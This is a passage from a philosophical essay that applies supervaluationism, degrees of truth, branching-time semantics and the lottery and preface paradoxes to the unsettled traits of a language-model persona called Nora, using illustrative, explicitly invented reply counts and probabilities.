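Lewis also offers a version that measures closeness from the world as the story's original community believed it to be. The two versions can give different answers. Suppose Nora has a goldfish. Real goldfish can remember things for weeks, but many people think they forget everything within seconds. Nora's goldfish has a decent memory on the first version, but may not on the second if the belief is common enough. It isn't obvious which community to use for a persona, because the candidates include the prompt's writer, the user, and the millions of people whose writing trained the model.

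The requirement that someone tells the story as known fact would wrongly make a boaster's claims true. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, discusses a song in which a stockman called Ugly Dave claims to be the best at everything and is obviously lying. Lewis gets this result by using worlds where the singing is what the singer pretends it is, namely Dave boasting. Likewise, a reply from Nora is presented as Nora talking, and she may be exaggerating. If she claims to have fixed a ship's engine with a teaspoon, it needn't be true that she did.

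Lewis admitted he couldn't explain how pretending to be Dave pretending to tell the truth differs from pretending to be Dave telling the truth. García-Carpintero thinks the difference depends on what the author invites people to imagine. This criterion is harder to apply when a language model wrote the reply.

### What happens to the logic

Under supervaluation, excluded middle (the law that "p or not p" is true for every statement p) holds, but bivalence (the principle that every statement is either true or false) fails. For example, "Nora had an accordion or she didn't" is supertrue, even though "Nora had an accordion" is neither supertrue nor superfalse.

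On the standard definition, called global validity, an argument is valid if its conclusion is supertrue whenever all its premises are. For ordinary statements this gives exactly classical logic. The trouble starts when the language includes a word for being settled. Let "determinately p" mean that p holds in every admissible completion, and assume for simplicity that the list of completions is itself precise. Then "determinately" has the same result in every row of the list, because it always looks at the whole list:

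| Statement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora had an accordion | true | false | true |
| Determinately, Nora had an accordion | false | false | false |
| If Nora had an accordion, then determinately she did | false | true | false |

The step from "Nora had an accordion" to "Determinately, Nora had an accordion" is globally valid, since a supertrue premise guarantees a supertrue conclusion. Three familiar rules then go wrong:

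- **Conditional proof** is the rule that if q follows from p, then "if p, then q" is a law. Here it would make the last row of the table a law, but that statement fails in A and C.
- **Contraposition** is the rule that if q follows from p, then "not p" follows from "not q". It would take us from "It is not determinate that Nora had an accordion", which is supertrue, to "Nora had no accordion", which is indeterminate.
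- **Reductio** is the rule that an assumption is false if it leads to a contradiction. Assume that Nora had an accordion. It follows that she determinately had one, which contradicts the table, so she had none. But if we start by assuming that she had none, the same steps prove that she had one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* lists these as rules that supervaluationists must reject, and credits the point to the philosopher Timothy Williamson. For personas, this seems a modest loss. If Nora says in the conversation that she had an accordion, her reply becomes part of the context and makes it determinate that she had one, whereas a researcher's merely supposing it doesn't change the context. The rules fail in arguments that treat a supposition as if Nora had already confirmed it.

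We can also avoid the failures by redefining a valid argument as one whose conclusion holds in each completion where its premises hold. The step from "accordion" to "determinately, accordion" is then invalid, because it fails in A, and the three rules hold again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) credits Michael Dummett with an alternative definition that avoids the problem, though Williamson has other objections to it. The entry also reports Delia Graff Fara's result that the rules fail even without the word "determinately" if consequence has to respect penumbral connections as well as logical form.

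*Future Contingency and Classical Indeterminism* defends a rival view that keeps bivalence and every classical rule. On this view, "p" doesn't entail "determinately p", so the rules don't have to be restricted. Applied to Nora, this means that "Nora had an accordion" is either true or false, but it isn't determinate which.

### Replies not yet sampled

A reply that the model hasn't produced yet is part of an open future, and one version of supervaluation deals with statements about open futures. Thomason (2007), in *Truth After the Fact in Indeterminist Tense Logic*, restates a method he proposed in 1970. He pictures time as a tree with one past and many possible futures. A complete path through the tree is a *history*. He first evaluates a statement at a moment along one history, so "it will rain" is true at moment *m* on history *h* if it rains at some later moment on *h*. He then counts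 the statement as true at *m*, without qualification, if it is true on every history that passes through *m*.

Nora's conversation makes a tree like this. Let *m*₀ be the moment just after the user asks who or what was in her room. The histories through *m*₀ are the different ways the conversation could continue. "Nora's next reply will mention an accordion" is true on some of them and false on others, so at *m*₀ neither it nor its negation is true. "Her next reply will mention an accordion or it won't" is true on all of them, so it is true at *m*₀.

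Leaving out 40 of the 1,000 replies was reasonable for working out what is true of Nora, but a prediction of her next reply has to allow for everything the program might print. "Nora had a brother or an accordion" is therefore supertrue, while "Her next reply will mention a brother or an accordion" isn't true at *m*₀, because the next reply might be "Mind your own business."

Suppose the reply comes at moment *m*₁ and is "Only an accordion." If "true at *m*₀" means true on every history through *m*₀, then it wasn't true at *m*₀ that she would mention an accordion, because some of those histories contain only the brother. Yet after the reply, it seems natural to say that it was true all along. Thomason's 2007 paper is mostly about this problem. He solves it by keeping track of two moments, the one at which we evaluate the statement and the latest one we treat as settled. If the latest settled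 moment is *m*₁, only histories that pass through *m*₁ count, and all of them include the accordion, so it was true at *m*₀ that she would mention it. It wasn't true if the latest settled moment is *m*₀, because then all the original histories still count.

This works well for weather, where only one branch ever happens, but a chat program can produce several. If the user regenerates the reply and Nora says "Just my brother," there is a second later moment, and looking back from it, it was true at *m*₀ that she would *not* mention an accordion. Both replies may be in the same chat history. Thomason's method gives a sensible answer for each branch, but it doesn't determine which branch to look back from.

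### An either-or with no true half

Many people dislike the idea that "p or q" can be true when neither p nor q is. The version with "some" sounds even worse, since it is supertrue that Nora takes some shoe size but not supertrue of any particular size that she takes it.

Fine's reply compares vagueness with ambiguity. Suppose John has gone to the river bank to fish, and someone says, "John went to the bank or he didn't." This is true whichever kind of bank the speaker means. But "John went to the bank" is true only if the speaker means a river bank, and "John didn't go to the bank" is true only if the speaker means a financial one, so neither half is true on both meanings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the sorites paradox, Rosanna Keefe concedes that these results are counterintuitive but says we should accept them because the theory does better overall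 than its rivals.

Personas allow a simpler reply. It is normal for an "or" statement to be true after phrases like "according to the witness" or "she believes that" when neither half is. Someone can believe that a coin landed heads or tails without believing either that it landed heads or that it landed tails. Lewis's "in the fiction" works the same way. Nora's prompt includes the words "a brother, an accordion, or both", so it is true according to the prompt that she had at least one of them, but not that she had a brother, nor that she had an accordion.

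This reply works only if statements about Nora are really about a description or a story. If she is an actual entity with gaps in her, like the virtual entity that Chalmers thinks users talk to, the objection is much harder to dismiss. Suppose Fine presses his hand against his eyes and "sees stars". He thinks excluded middle should hold for "I see many stars" if the sentence is a vague description of a precise experience, but he concedes that it should fail if the sentence is a precise description of an experience that is itself vague. A Nora with real gaps looks more like the second case. The first reading therefore fits best with the view that personas are fictional characters.

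A further objection, to the method itself, is that if a statement comes out true however someone finishes the description, that may only show that it *would* be true once somebody finished it. The encyclopedia's entry on vagueness describes this worry about ambiguous sentences, and Fodor and Lepore, in *What Can't Be Evaluated, Can't Be Evaluated*, deny that supervaluation can save classical logic for sentences with truth-value gaps. The objection hardly matters for "brother or accordion", because the prompt already contains it. For "Nora had an accordion or she didn't", the best defence is probably that readers take it for granted as soon as they learn she is a person who had a childhood, before anyone completes the description.

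### Whether supertruth is truth

Williamson's other charge is more serious. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness explains, it starts from a principle associated with the logician Alfred Tarski, that a statement "p" is true if and only if p. Applied to Nora, the argument goes:

1. "Nora had an accordion" is true if and only if Nora had an accordion, and "Nora had no accordion" is true if and only if she had none.
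2. Nora had an accordion or she had none.
3. So either "Nora had an accordion" is true or "Nora had no accordion" is true.

If "true" means supertrue, step 3 is wrong, since neither statement is supertrue. Supervaluationists accept step 2, so they have to give up step 1. Williamson concludes that supertruth isn't truth, because step 1 is about as basic as any principle about truth can be.

Supervaluationists can keep a weaker link, since under global validity "p" and "'p' is true" each follow from the other. But the conditional "if Nora had an accordion, then it is true that she had one" fails, for the same reason that the version with "determinately" failed above. Thomason met this problem too. In 1970 he gave his formal language a word for "true" that kept the link. This made "it is true that p or it is true that not p" a law of the language, though it was false according to his own theory,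 a mismatch he later found "jarring".

Nicholas Smith's *plurivaluationism*, described in the encyclopedia's entry on the sorites, gives up more. On his view, the only facts about meaning are facts about what is true in each acceptable interpretation, and "simply true" is just a convenient way of talking about all of them together. For Nora, the only such facts would be what is true in each of the three completions, and "supertrue" would be shorthand for "true in all three".

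This seems the better option for personas. Williamson's objection no longer applies, because nobody is claiming that supertruth is what "true" means. But from the first reading we then learn what Nora's context has settled, which is not quite the question we began with. If someone still asks whether Nora really had an accordion, we can only show them the list.

### Traits worth arguing about

Shoe sizes and blood types are easy cases because nobody cares about them. Some philosophers of literature complain that truth-value gaps are too crude for the questions readers do care about, such as a character's motives. In Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw*, a governess either sees ghosts or imagines them. Whether the ghosts are real would be indeterminate in the same way as Lestrade's blood type, although only the ghosts give readers much to discuss.

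The same can happen with a persona. Suppose that over a long conversation, Nora mentions that her brother snored, that he borrowed her tools, and that she still has his coat. One user hears resentment and another hears affection. Each interpretation changes how the user understands all three remarks, whereas a guess at her shoe size would only add a missing detail.

Supervaluation can represent some of this. It may be supertrue that *if* Nora was fond of her brother, the remark about snoring was a tease. But supervaluation can't represent that one interpretation makes better sense of the coat than the other. That comparison requires the sort of reasoning people use to understand each other's behaviour. So the complaint seems right, but it shows that the method is incomplete rather than that its verdicts are wrong.

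García-Carpintero handles the two kinds of gap differently. For silly questions, such as what Lestrade's blood type is, he counts as true only what holds in all the relevant worlds. For *The Turn of the Screw*, he thinks it is better to allow several correct interpretations and count as true whatever holds in any of them.

### Truth in some completion

Lewis proposed this more generous rule, which he calls the *method of union*, for stories that contradict themselves. Watson has only one war wound, but it is in his shoulder in one Holmes story and in his leg in another. No possible world fits both, so applying Lewis's analysis directly would make every statement true in the stories. Lewis therefore divides the inconsistent fiction into consistent fragments and works out what is true in each.

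In 1978 Lewis counted a statement as true in the whole fiction if it was true in *every* fragment, which he calls the *method of intersection*. By 1983 he preferred the *method of union*, which counts a statement as true if it is true in *some* fragment. Intersection keeps the truths consistent but loses details that the stories explicitly state, such as where Watson was wounded. Union keeps those details, but we can't always combine two truths into one. It is true that Watson was wounded in the shoulder, and true that he was wounded in the leg, but not true that he was wounded in both.

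Union gives strange results for ordinary open traits. Nora would both have an accordion and not have one, and she would wear every shoe size that fits the context. Union is more useful when a persona contradicts itself. Suppose Nora says early in a conversation that her brother was a baker all his life, and fifty messages later that he was a plumber all his life. No consistent completion fits the whole context, so every statement is vacuously supertrue. If we split the conversation into two consistent parts, it is true under intersection that he had a trade. Under union, it is true that he was a baker and true that he was a plumber, but not true that he was both.

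Union and intersection are duals, because a statement is true in some completion exactly when its negation is not true in every completion. Subvaluationism is the theory of vagueness that counts a statement as true if it is true in some completion. According to the encyclopedia's entry on the sorites, Stanisław Jaśkowski published such a logic a decade before anyone proposed what was in effect a supervaluationist treatment of vagueness.

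### What 300 replies can show

Suppose researchers collect 300 admissible replies about Nora's childhood home, and all of them put it near the sea. If exceptions occur at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent replies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate compatible with the sample at 95% confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so that rate is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

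With 300 replies, the limit is 1%. If one admissible reply in a hundred put the house inland, a sample of 300 would still contain no inland house about 5% of the time. The 634 replies that made Nora's brother older than her are consistent with a younger brother in up to about one admissible reply in 210. To lower the limit to one in a million, the researchers would need three million replies, all from the same context at the same temperature, and all sorted correctly.

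The limit never reaches zero, however many replies they collect, and the first reading allows no exceptions.

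## Truth weighted by the model's probabilities

On the first reading, a statement that fails in one admissible reply in a million gets the same verdict as "Nora had an accordion", which fails in more than a third of the completions by weight. This seems to lose useful information. One way to keep it is to add up the weights of the completions where a statement holds and treat the total as its degree of truth.

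### Degrees from completions

Lewis (1970), in *General Semantics*, suggested weighting truth this way for vague words. He imagines that only "cool" and "warm" are vague, and that a *delineation* fixes an exact boundary temperature between them. "This is cool" is true at some delineations and false at others. Given a measure that spreads a total of 1 over the delineations, the sentence's degree of truth is the measure of the delineations where it is true. Hans Kamp proposed a similar theory in 1975. According to Kennedy (2006), in *Partial Models, Supervaluation and Degrees of Truth*, Kamp starts from a partial description that leaves some cases open, and takes a statement's degree of truth to be the probability of the completions that make it true.

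For Nora, these degrees are the totals in the bottom row of her table: 0.66 for the brother, 0.64 for the accordion and 0.30 for both. Iacona and Iaquinto (2025) prove in *Quantitative supervaluationism* that degrees defined in this way obey the laws of probability. Logical truths get 1, contradictions get 0, and the degrees of a statement and its negation add up to 1, so "Nora had no accordion" gets 0.36.

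A supertrue statement always has degree 1, but a statement with degree 1 isn't always supertrue. If a sampler never produces B, then B has no weight and "Nora had an accordion" has degree 1, but the statement isn't supertrue as long as B is admissible. *Degree supervaluational logic* (Williams 2010) uses endless coin tosses to show that the same problem arises in infinite cases. If Nora tosses a fair coin every morning in a story without an end, the chance of *n* heads in a row is 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so "Nora gets tails at least once" has degree 1. It still isn't supertrue, because a story in which she gets heads every morning contradicts nothing.

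Some claims can be compared without numbers. "Nora had an accordion" is at least as true as "Nora had both a brother and an accordion", because it holds in every completion where she had both. This test can't compare the brother with the accordion, since B has a brother but no accordion and C has an accordion but no brother. The weights do rank them, 0.66 to 0.64, but it isn't obvious that this ranking means anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the sorites paradox raises a similar worry about degrees of truth in general. If two reddish patches differ in hue and brightness, there may be no answer to which is redder.

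### Why the parts don't determine the whole

Fuzzy logic, which also uses truth values between 0 and 1, usually gives an "and" statement the lower of its two parts' values. "Nora had both" would get 0.64. Multiplying the two values gives 0.42. The correct value is 0.30, the probability of A, because only A includes both.

Multiplication would be correct if having a brother made an accordion neither more nor less likely, and the fuzzy rule would be correct if every Nora with an accordion also had a brother. Neither is true here, because the prompt rules out an empty room. The two weights, 0.66 and 0.64, add up to 1.30, so they have to overlap by at least 0.30, and with no empty rooms they overlap by exactly that much. If the prompt had allowed an empty room, the same weights could have overlapped by anything from 0.30 to 0.64. A formula that uses only those two weights can't be right for both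 prompts.

The fuzzy rule for "or" has the same problem. It takes the higher of the two degrees, which is 0.66, but "Nora had a brother or an accordion" has degree 0.66 + 0.64 − 0.30 = 1.

The philosopher Dorothy Edgington uses degrees with this structure in her theory of vagueness and calls them *verities*. As Keefe (2021) describes the theory in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, the verity of "p and q" is the verity of p times the conditional verity of q given p, which is the value q would have if we decided to count p as definitely true. For Nora, the conditional verity of a brother given an accordion is about 0.47, the brother's weight in the example where she had already mentioned the accordion. Multiplying this by 0.64, the verity of the accordion, gives 0.30 again.

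Verities also limit how much a valid argument can lose. The conclusion can't fall short of 1 by more than its premises do in total. "Nora had a brother" falls short by 0.34 and "Nora had an accordion" by 0.36. "Nora had both", which follows from them, falls short by 0.70, the most the rule allows. (This loss causes trouble for any rule that turns high degrees into plain truth.)

### What 0.64 might measure

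It is hard to explain where the numbers in theories of vagueness come from. According to Decock and Douven (2017), Edgington doesn't say what verities derive from or why they should be probabilities. Decock and Douven try to derive verities from how our concepts relate to each other. The simplest option Williams considers is to count completions, so that a statement true in two out of three gets 2/3. But if the researchers start distinguishing piano accordions from button accordions, A and C each become two completions. Four out of five completions then include an accordion, and the accordion claim's degree of truth rises from 0.67 to 0.80, although nothing about Nora has changed.

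The model's probabilities avoid this problem because splitting a completion divides its weight among the parts. This gives us a well-defined set of weights for Nora, but we still have to work out what they measure.

On the simplest interpretation, 0.64 is the chance that Nora will say she had an accordion, given that her reply is an admissible completion. Without that condition, the chance is about 0.61, because 614 of the 1,000 replies the researchers sampled included an accordion. This interpretation requires only a fixed context, question and sampling setup, and anyone can test it by generating more replies. Both numbers are probabilities of what Nora will say next, and by themselves they don't tell us anything about her childhood.

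To treat 0.64 as a degree of truth, we need to explain why a completion should count for more when the model produces it more often. A bath can be cool to a degree because its temperature can lie between cool and warm, but in each completion Nora either has an accordion or doesn't. Iacona and Iaquinto suggest that completions could be admissible to different degrees. That would help if the weights measured how well each completion suits her, but they don't seem to. The prompt doesn't favor any of the three options (a brother, an accordion or both), and if B has the highest weight, that may only be because many people in the training data had brothers.

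The tendencies a model gets from training are plausibly part of who Nora is when they affect her manner of speaking. This is less plausible for facts about her past, such as whether she grew up with brothers, because a trait doesn't suit a character better just by being common. A left-handed Nora would be rarer than a right-handed one but just as legitimate.

Edgington describes verities as degrees of closeness to clear truth and avoids calling them degrees of truth. She keeps bivalence, so on her view "Nora had an accordion" would be either true or false as well as having a verity of 0.64. *Verities and truth-values* disputes her arguments that verities aren't additional truth values.

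### What a reader should believe

The number could instead be a reader's reasonable *credence*, or degree of confidence. If a reader knows the table and the settings, their credence that Nora will give a particular answer next should equal the chance that she gives it. It is harder to say how confident they should be that she had an accordion.

Williams contrasts two answers. The first, which he finds in work by Hartry Field, is that anyone who is sure a matter is indeterminate should reject both sides, giving each a credence of 0. This follows from global validity, the standard supervaluationist definition of a valid argument, if we also accept that nobody should be less confident of a valid argument's conclusion than of its only premise. Under global validity, "Nora had an accordion" entails "Determinately, Nora had an accordion". A reader who has seen the table gives the second statement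 a credence of 0, so they must also give the first a credence of 0. The same reasoning applies to "Nora had no accordion".

The other answer is that credence should match the degree, giving 0.64 for the accordion and 0.36 against. Williams works out a logic for this answer in which, strangely, a statement can entail q and entail r without entailing "q and r".

Iacona and Iaquinto distinguish a statement's truth from its *credibility*, the degree to which it is rational to accept it. A credibility of 0.64 is compatible with a hidden fact about the accordion and with there being no truth about it at all. If there is a hidden fact, the reader can be uncertain about it, but would still need a reason to think the model's probabilities are a good guide to it. If there isn't, it's hard to see what the 0.64 is confidence in, since a bet on Nora's accordion could only be settled by her next reply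 and would therefore be a bet about the reply.

### The model's own confidence

Researchers often treat a model's probabilities as its degrees of confidence, or credences. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers generally mean this literally. Keeling and Street think models plausibly have credences but find the evidence inconclusive, and they doubt that current methods would measure them reliably.

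One of those methods is to ask the same question many times. If a model names David Fincher in 95 out of 100 answers about who directed *Fight Club*, researchers may infer that it is about 95% confident. Keeling and Street think this could work under the right sampling conditions, but they point out that nobody has explained why a model's credences should reliably show up in how often it gives each answer.

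Applied to Nora, the method would give the model a credence of 0.64 that she had an accordion. But who directed *Fight Club* is a fact independent of what the model says, and there may be no such fact about whether Nora had an accordion. A novelist who hasn't decided whether her character owned an accordion could be 64% likely to mention one in tomorrow's chapter without being 64% confident that the character owned it.

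The 0.64 also doesn't measure how sure Nora is. If a user asks her how sure she is after she has mentioned the accordion, she will probably say she is quite sure and give a reason, such as having slept next to it.

### Changing the temperature

All these interpretations need a particular set of weights, and the weights depend on the temperature. If we treat A, B and C as single tokens, they change like this:

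| Temperature | A: both | B: brother only | C: accordion only | "Nora had an accordion" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

The first row doesn't add up to 1 because of rounding. At a temperature of 0.1, B's small lead becomes a large one. Below a temperature of about 0.155, Nora is more likely to have had no accordion than to have had one. "Nora had a brother or an accordion" has degree 1 at every temperature.

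Keeling and Street think the best candidate for a non-arbitrary temperature is the one used in training, which is typically 1. Training adjusts the model's probabilities at that setting to fit the text, so other settings distort what it has learned. For the same reason, they recommend sampling from the whole distribution, without a top-p or top-k cutoff.

There is another argument for 1. Real replies contain several tokens, and the program applies the temperature to each one separately. As with top-p, the order in which Nora mentions things then matters, even if the weights at temperature 1 are the same:

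| How the reply is built | "Accordion" at temperature 1 | "Accordion" at temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer in one token | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Brother first, then accordion | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Accordion first, then brother | 0.64 | over 0.99 |

If the accordion comes first, the two options have probabilities 0.64 and 0.36, and a low temperature makes the more probable one almost certain. If the brother comes first, the program at the same low temperature almost always includes him and then usually leaves out the accordion, because 55% of the replies with a brother have no accordion. At temperature 1, multiplying the probabilities along each route gives back the original weights.

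The effect of setting the temperature to 1 depends on the scale that training gave the model's scores. If a developer multiplied all the scores in the model's last layer by ten, the altered model would behave at temperature 1 exactly as the old one did at 0.1. Most chatbots also go through more than one kind of training. Later stages reward replies that people or automated graders prefer, so the final probabilities at temperature 1 needn't match how often anything occurs in human writing.

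The right temperature for calculating the chance of what Nora will say next is the one her operator uses. At 0.1 in the one-token case, that chance is 0.42 among admissible replies. Temperature 1 is a better choice if the weights are supposed to reflect what the model has learned. But users who only talk to Nora at 0.1 could reasonably object that those weights don't describe the Nora they know.

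### Adding up the paraphrases

Models assign probabilities to tokens, while the degrees belong to statements, so researchers need a way to get from one to the other. Keeling and Street examine several rules for yes-or-no questions and reject them all as measures of a model's credence. To see how much the choice matters, suppose a user asks Nora, "Did you have an accordion?" and the model gives these probabilities (invented, like the rest) to the first word of her answer:

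- "Yes": 0.30
- "Aye": 0.18
- "No": 0.27
- "Probably": 0.20
- anything else: 0.05

Counting only "Yes" gives 0.30, but "Aye" means the same thing, and adding it gives 0.48. The total for "no" is only 0.27, so a quarter of the probability is on answers that are neither. Dividing 0.48 by the combined total for "yes" and "no", 0.75, gives 0.64. Keeling and Street object that this last rule discards "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the question, and they see no obvious way to combine a 20% chance of "Probably" with a 48% chance of a plain yes.

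This objection is less damaging for a persona than for a model's credence. The researchers can treat "Probably" like "I can't remember", as an answer about her memory that leaves the question about the accordion open. But "Probably" has a share of 0.20, so leaving it out could change the weights a great deal.

Longer replies have too many possible wordings to list, so researchers have to sample replies and group them by meaning, as with Nora's piles. Keeling and Street credit the grouping to Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, whose 2023 method, *semantic entropy*, was designed to detect uncertainty in a model. It puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, adds up the probabilities in each group, and calculates the entropy of the totals, −Σ *w* log₂ *w*, where *w* is a group's total probability. The entropy is 0 if every answer means the same thing, and it rises as the probability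 spreads across groups. A persona who always claims an accordion, in ten equally likely wordings, has an entropy of about 3.3 bits if we count wordings but 0 if we count meanings. Nora's three completions give 1.58 bits, almost the maximum for three answers.

Mutual implication is too strict a test for Nora's piles. "Just my brother. He snored." implies "Just my brother", but "Just my brother" doesn't imply that he snored, so the method would separate two replies that both belong in pile B. The researchers need to compare only what each reply implies about the room. They also need the individual weights, because entropy measures how spread out the answers are but doesn't show which answer has the most weight.

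Later work has modified the method. Kernel language entropy uses degrees of similarity instead of all-or-nothing groups, which suits borderline cases such as a concertina, but it doesn't produce a list of completions whose weights we could add up. Semantic entropy probes are designed to predict the entropy from the network's internal activity, without generating many answers.

Sampling also limits how precise the weights are. With 960 admissible replies, the margin of error on the accordion's 0.64 is about 0.03 at 95% confidence. B's lead over C, 346 replies to 326, could easily be due to chance. The researchers would need about 6,700 admissible replies for a gap of that size to exceed the usual 95% margin, so they can't yet say whether the brother or the accordion is "truer".

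### Lying and guessing

How often someone says something is usually a poor measure of whether it's true. If the prompt stated that Nora never owned an accordion but liked to pretend she had, she might say she had in 70% of her replies, and the claim would be false every time.

A defender of the probability weights can answer that this trait is settled, whereas the question about Nora's accordion is still open. A lie requires an existing truth, and there is no truth about the accordion before she answers. Once the researchers have dealt with replies that reveal a lie, like the one that mentions the accordion case under the bed, only the probability weights seem able to settle the question.

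This defence works against the charge of lying, but it doesn't show that the weights settle the matter, and perhaps nothing does. If nobody has chosen a date for a party and most of the guests expect it to be on Saturday, their expectation doesn't make it true, or 64% true, that the party is on Saturday.

Guessing is a more serious problem. Suppose a user asks Nora on which day of the week her great-grandmother was born, and 40% of her replies are something like "Tuesday, I think." She has probably never known. Even in a completion where she says Tuesday, her great-grandmother may have been born on a Friday, so 0.40 is the weight of Nora guessing Tuesday, not the weight of the birth having been on a Tuesday. The frequency of an answer can stand in for the weight of the trait only when the persona would plainly know the answer. It is reasonable to assume that Nora knows whether there is an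 accordion in her own bedroom, but much less reasonable to assume that she knows her blood type or what her brother thought of her.

The researchers could also ask the same model to continue a third-person story about Nora, beginning with a description of her room. A narrator has no reason to guess or show off, so the accordion might appear in half of those stories instead of 64%, and nothing in the prompt gives a reason to prefer either number.

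## Why a probability threshold gives inconsistent descriptions

A degree of 0.64 is little help to someone who just wants to know whether Nora had an accordion. The threshold rule turns it into a yes or no by counting a statement as true if its weight reaches a fixed level. But the rule can give inconsistent descriptions, whatever the weights measure.

Suppose the threshold is 0.6. Three statements about Nora pass:

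- "Nora had a brother" (0.66)
- "Nora had an accordion" (0.64)
- "Nora did not have both" (0.70)

Any two of these can be true together, but not all three, so a character sheet that listed all three would describe a Nora who fits none of the completions.

Philosophers usually treat this as a rule for belief and call it the *Lockean thesis*. In *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) state it as the claim that it is rational to believe a statement if its probability is above a certain threshold. The threshold has to be more than one half, or a statement and its negation could both pass. In *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, Douven notes that the thesis looks plausible but conflicts with two other principles that look just as plausible. One is that if it is rational to believe each of two statements, it is rational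 to believe that both are true. The other is that it is not rational to believe a contradiction.

For Nora, a higher threshold helps:

| Threshold | What passes, besides "brother or accordion" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.50, up to 0.64 | brother; accordion; not both | contradiction |
| above 0.64, up to 0.66 | brother; not both | consistent, but "no accordion" follows and doesn't pass |
| above 0.66, up to 0.70 | not both | consistent, and everything that follows passes |
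| above 0.70, below 1 | nothing | consistent, and everything that follows passes |

So why not use 0.99 for every persona and be done with it?

### Nora's birthday

Henry Kyburg answered the general version of this question in 1961 with the lottery paradox, which *Probabilistic Acceptance* (Kyburg, 2013) restates. For any threshold 1 − ε, in a fair lottery with at least 1/ε tickets, each ticket is likely enough to lose that "this ticket will lose" passes the threshold. "Some ticket will win" also passes, but these statements cannot all be true.

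Suppose Nora's birthday is unstated and the model spreads its probability evenly over the 366 possible dates. "Nora's birthday isn't 1 January" then has a weight of 365/366, or about 0.997, and so does the same statement about every other date. At a threshold of 0.99, it is true of Nora that her birthday isn't on any of the 366 dates, and also true that she has a birthday. A threshold of 0.999 avoids this contradiction, but it returns if the user asks for the year as well, because twenty possible years give about 7,300 dates and the weight of each statement rises above 0.999.

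Real models probably give some dates more often than others, but the rule still fails. Suppose 14 March gets 0.20 and the other dates share the rest equally. "It isn't 14 March" then has a weight of 0.80 and falls below the threshold, while the other 365 denials still pass. Those denials are consistent with each other, but together they imply that Nora's birthday is 14 March, even though four out of five replies give another date. Kyburg finds the same fault in Keith Lehrer's revised rule, which accepts a probable statement only if it is more probable than anything that conflicts with it. In a lottery where every ticket has a slightly different chance, Lehrer's rule can be applied ticket by ticket until only the most likely winner remains, and that ticket may still have a tiny chance of winning.

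### A character sheet with 69 entries

D. C. Makinson's preface paradox (1965) leads to inconsistency even without the mutually exclusive possibilities of the lottery. An author has good grounds for every statement in her new book. But she has found mistakes in all her earlier books, so she also has good grounds for writing in the preface that this one contains a mistake.

Suppose a sheet lists 69 independent traits for Nora, each with a weight of 0.99. Although each entry is nearly certain, the probability that a completion matches the whole sheet is 0.99⁶⁹, or just under one half. With 459 such traits, the weight of "at least one entry is wrong" reaches 0.99, so that statement counts as true under the rule, along with every entry on the sheet.

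John Pollock thought the two paradoxes should be treated differently, because when one lottery ticket loses, the others become more likely to win. Kyburg disagreed, citing work by Goodwin and Neufeld which shows that the paradox also arises in many real lotteries whose tickets are independent.

A persona's traits usually aren't independent. The whole sheet has a weight of 0.99 if all the exceptions to it occur in the same 1% of completions, by weight, but 0.31 if no two exceptions occur together.

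### Adams's bound

The 0.31 comes from the same limit on valid arguments that applies to verities, which Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, credits to the philosopher Ernest Adams. If u is a statement's improbability, or 1 minus its probability, the limit for a conclusion C that follows from premises P₁ to Pₙ is:

u(C) ≤ u(P₁) + u(P₂) + … + u(Pₙ)

If an argument is valid, its conclusion can fail only in completions where at least one premise fails. The probability that the conclusion fails is therefore no greater than the sum of the probabilities that each premise fails. The sum can be higher because it counts a completion once for each premise that fails in it.

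Adams and Levine's *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* adds that the bound can't be improved in general. If an argument needs all its premises, some assignment of probabilities makes the conclusion as improbable as the bound allows. Nora's three statements are an example, since their improbabilities (0.34, 0.36 and 0.30) add up to 1, the smallest total at which three statements can be jointly impossible.

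The bound gives the lowest weight a conclusion can have when every premise only just passes the threshold:

| Premises used | Threshold 0.99 | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reasoning from a single accepted statement is therefore always safe. With a threshold of 0.99, reasoning from a few premises is also safe if we can tolerate a conclusion whose probability is slightly below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, even two premises are too many, because the conclusion's probability can fall far below the threshold.

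A conclusion drawn from many premises is more reliable when it doesn't require all of them to be true. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey in which 629 of 1,000 people say they are Democrats. One wrong record could make it false that exactly 629 are Democrats, so "at least 600 are" is a much safer conclusion. Similarly, the average number of wrong entries on Nora's 69-item sheet is 0.69, so completions with ten or more wrong entries have a total weight of at most 0.069. "At least 60 of these entries are right" therefore has a weight of at least 0.93, whether or not the traits are independent.

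### Voting on one trait at a time

Engineers often apply a threshold of one half without describing it that way. In self-consistency, a program samples several answers to a question and keeps the most frequent one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) credits the method to Wang and colleagues (2022) and uses it as the baseline for newer methods. A vote on a single question with one short answer can't contradict itself, but the results can contradict each other when someone votes separately on several connected questions, for example to fill in a character sheet.

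Suppose three replies from Nora happen to include one of each kind:

| Reply | Brother? | Accordion? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

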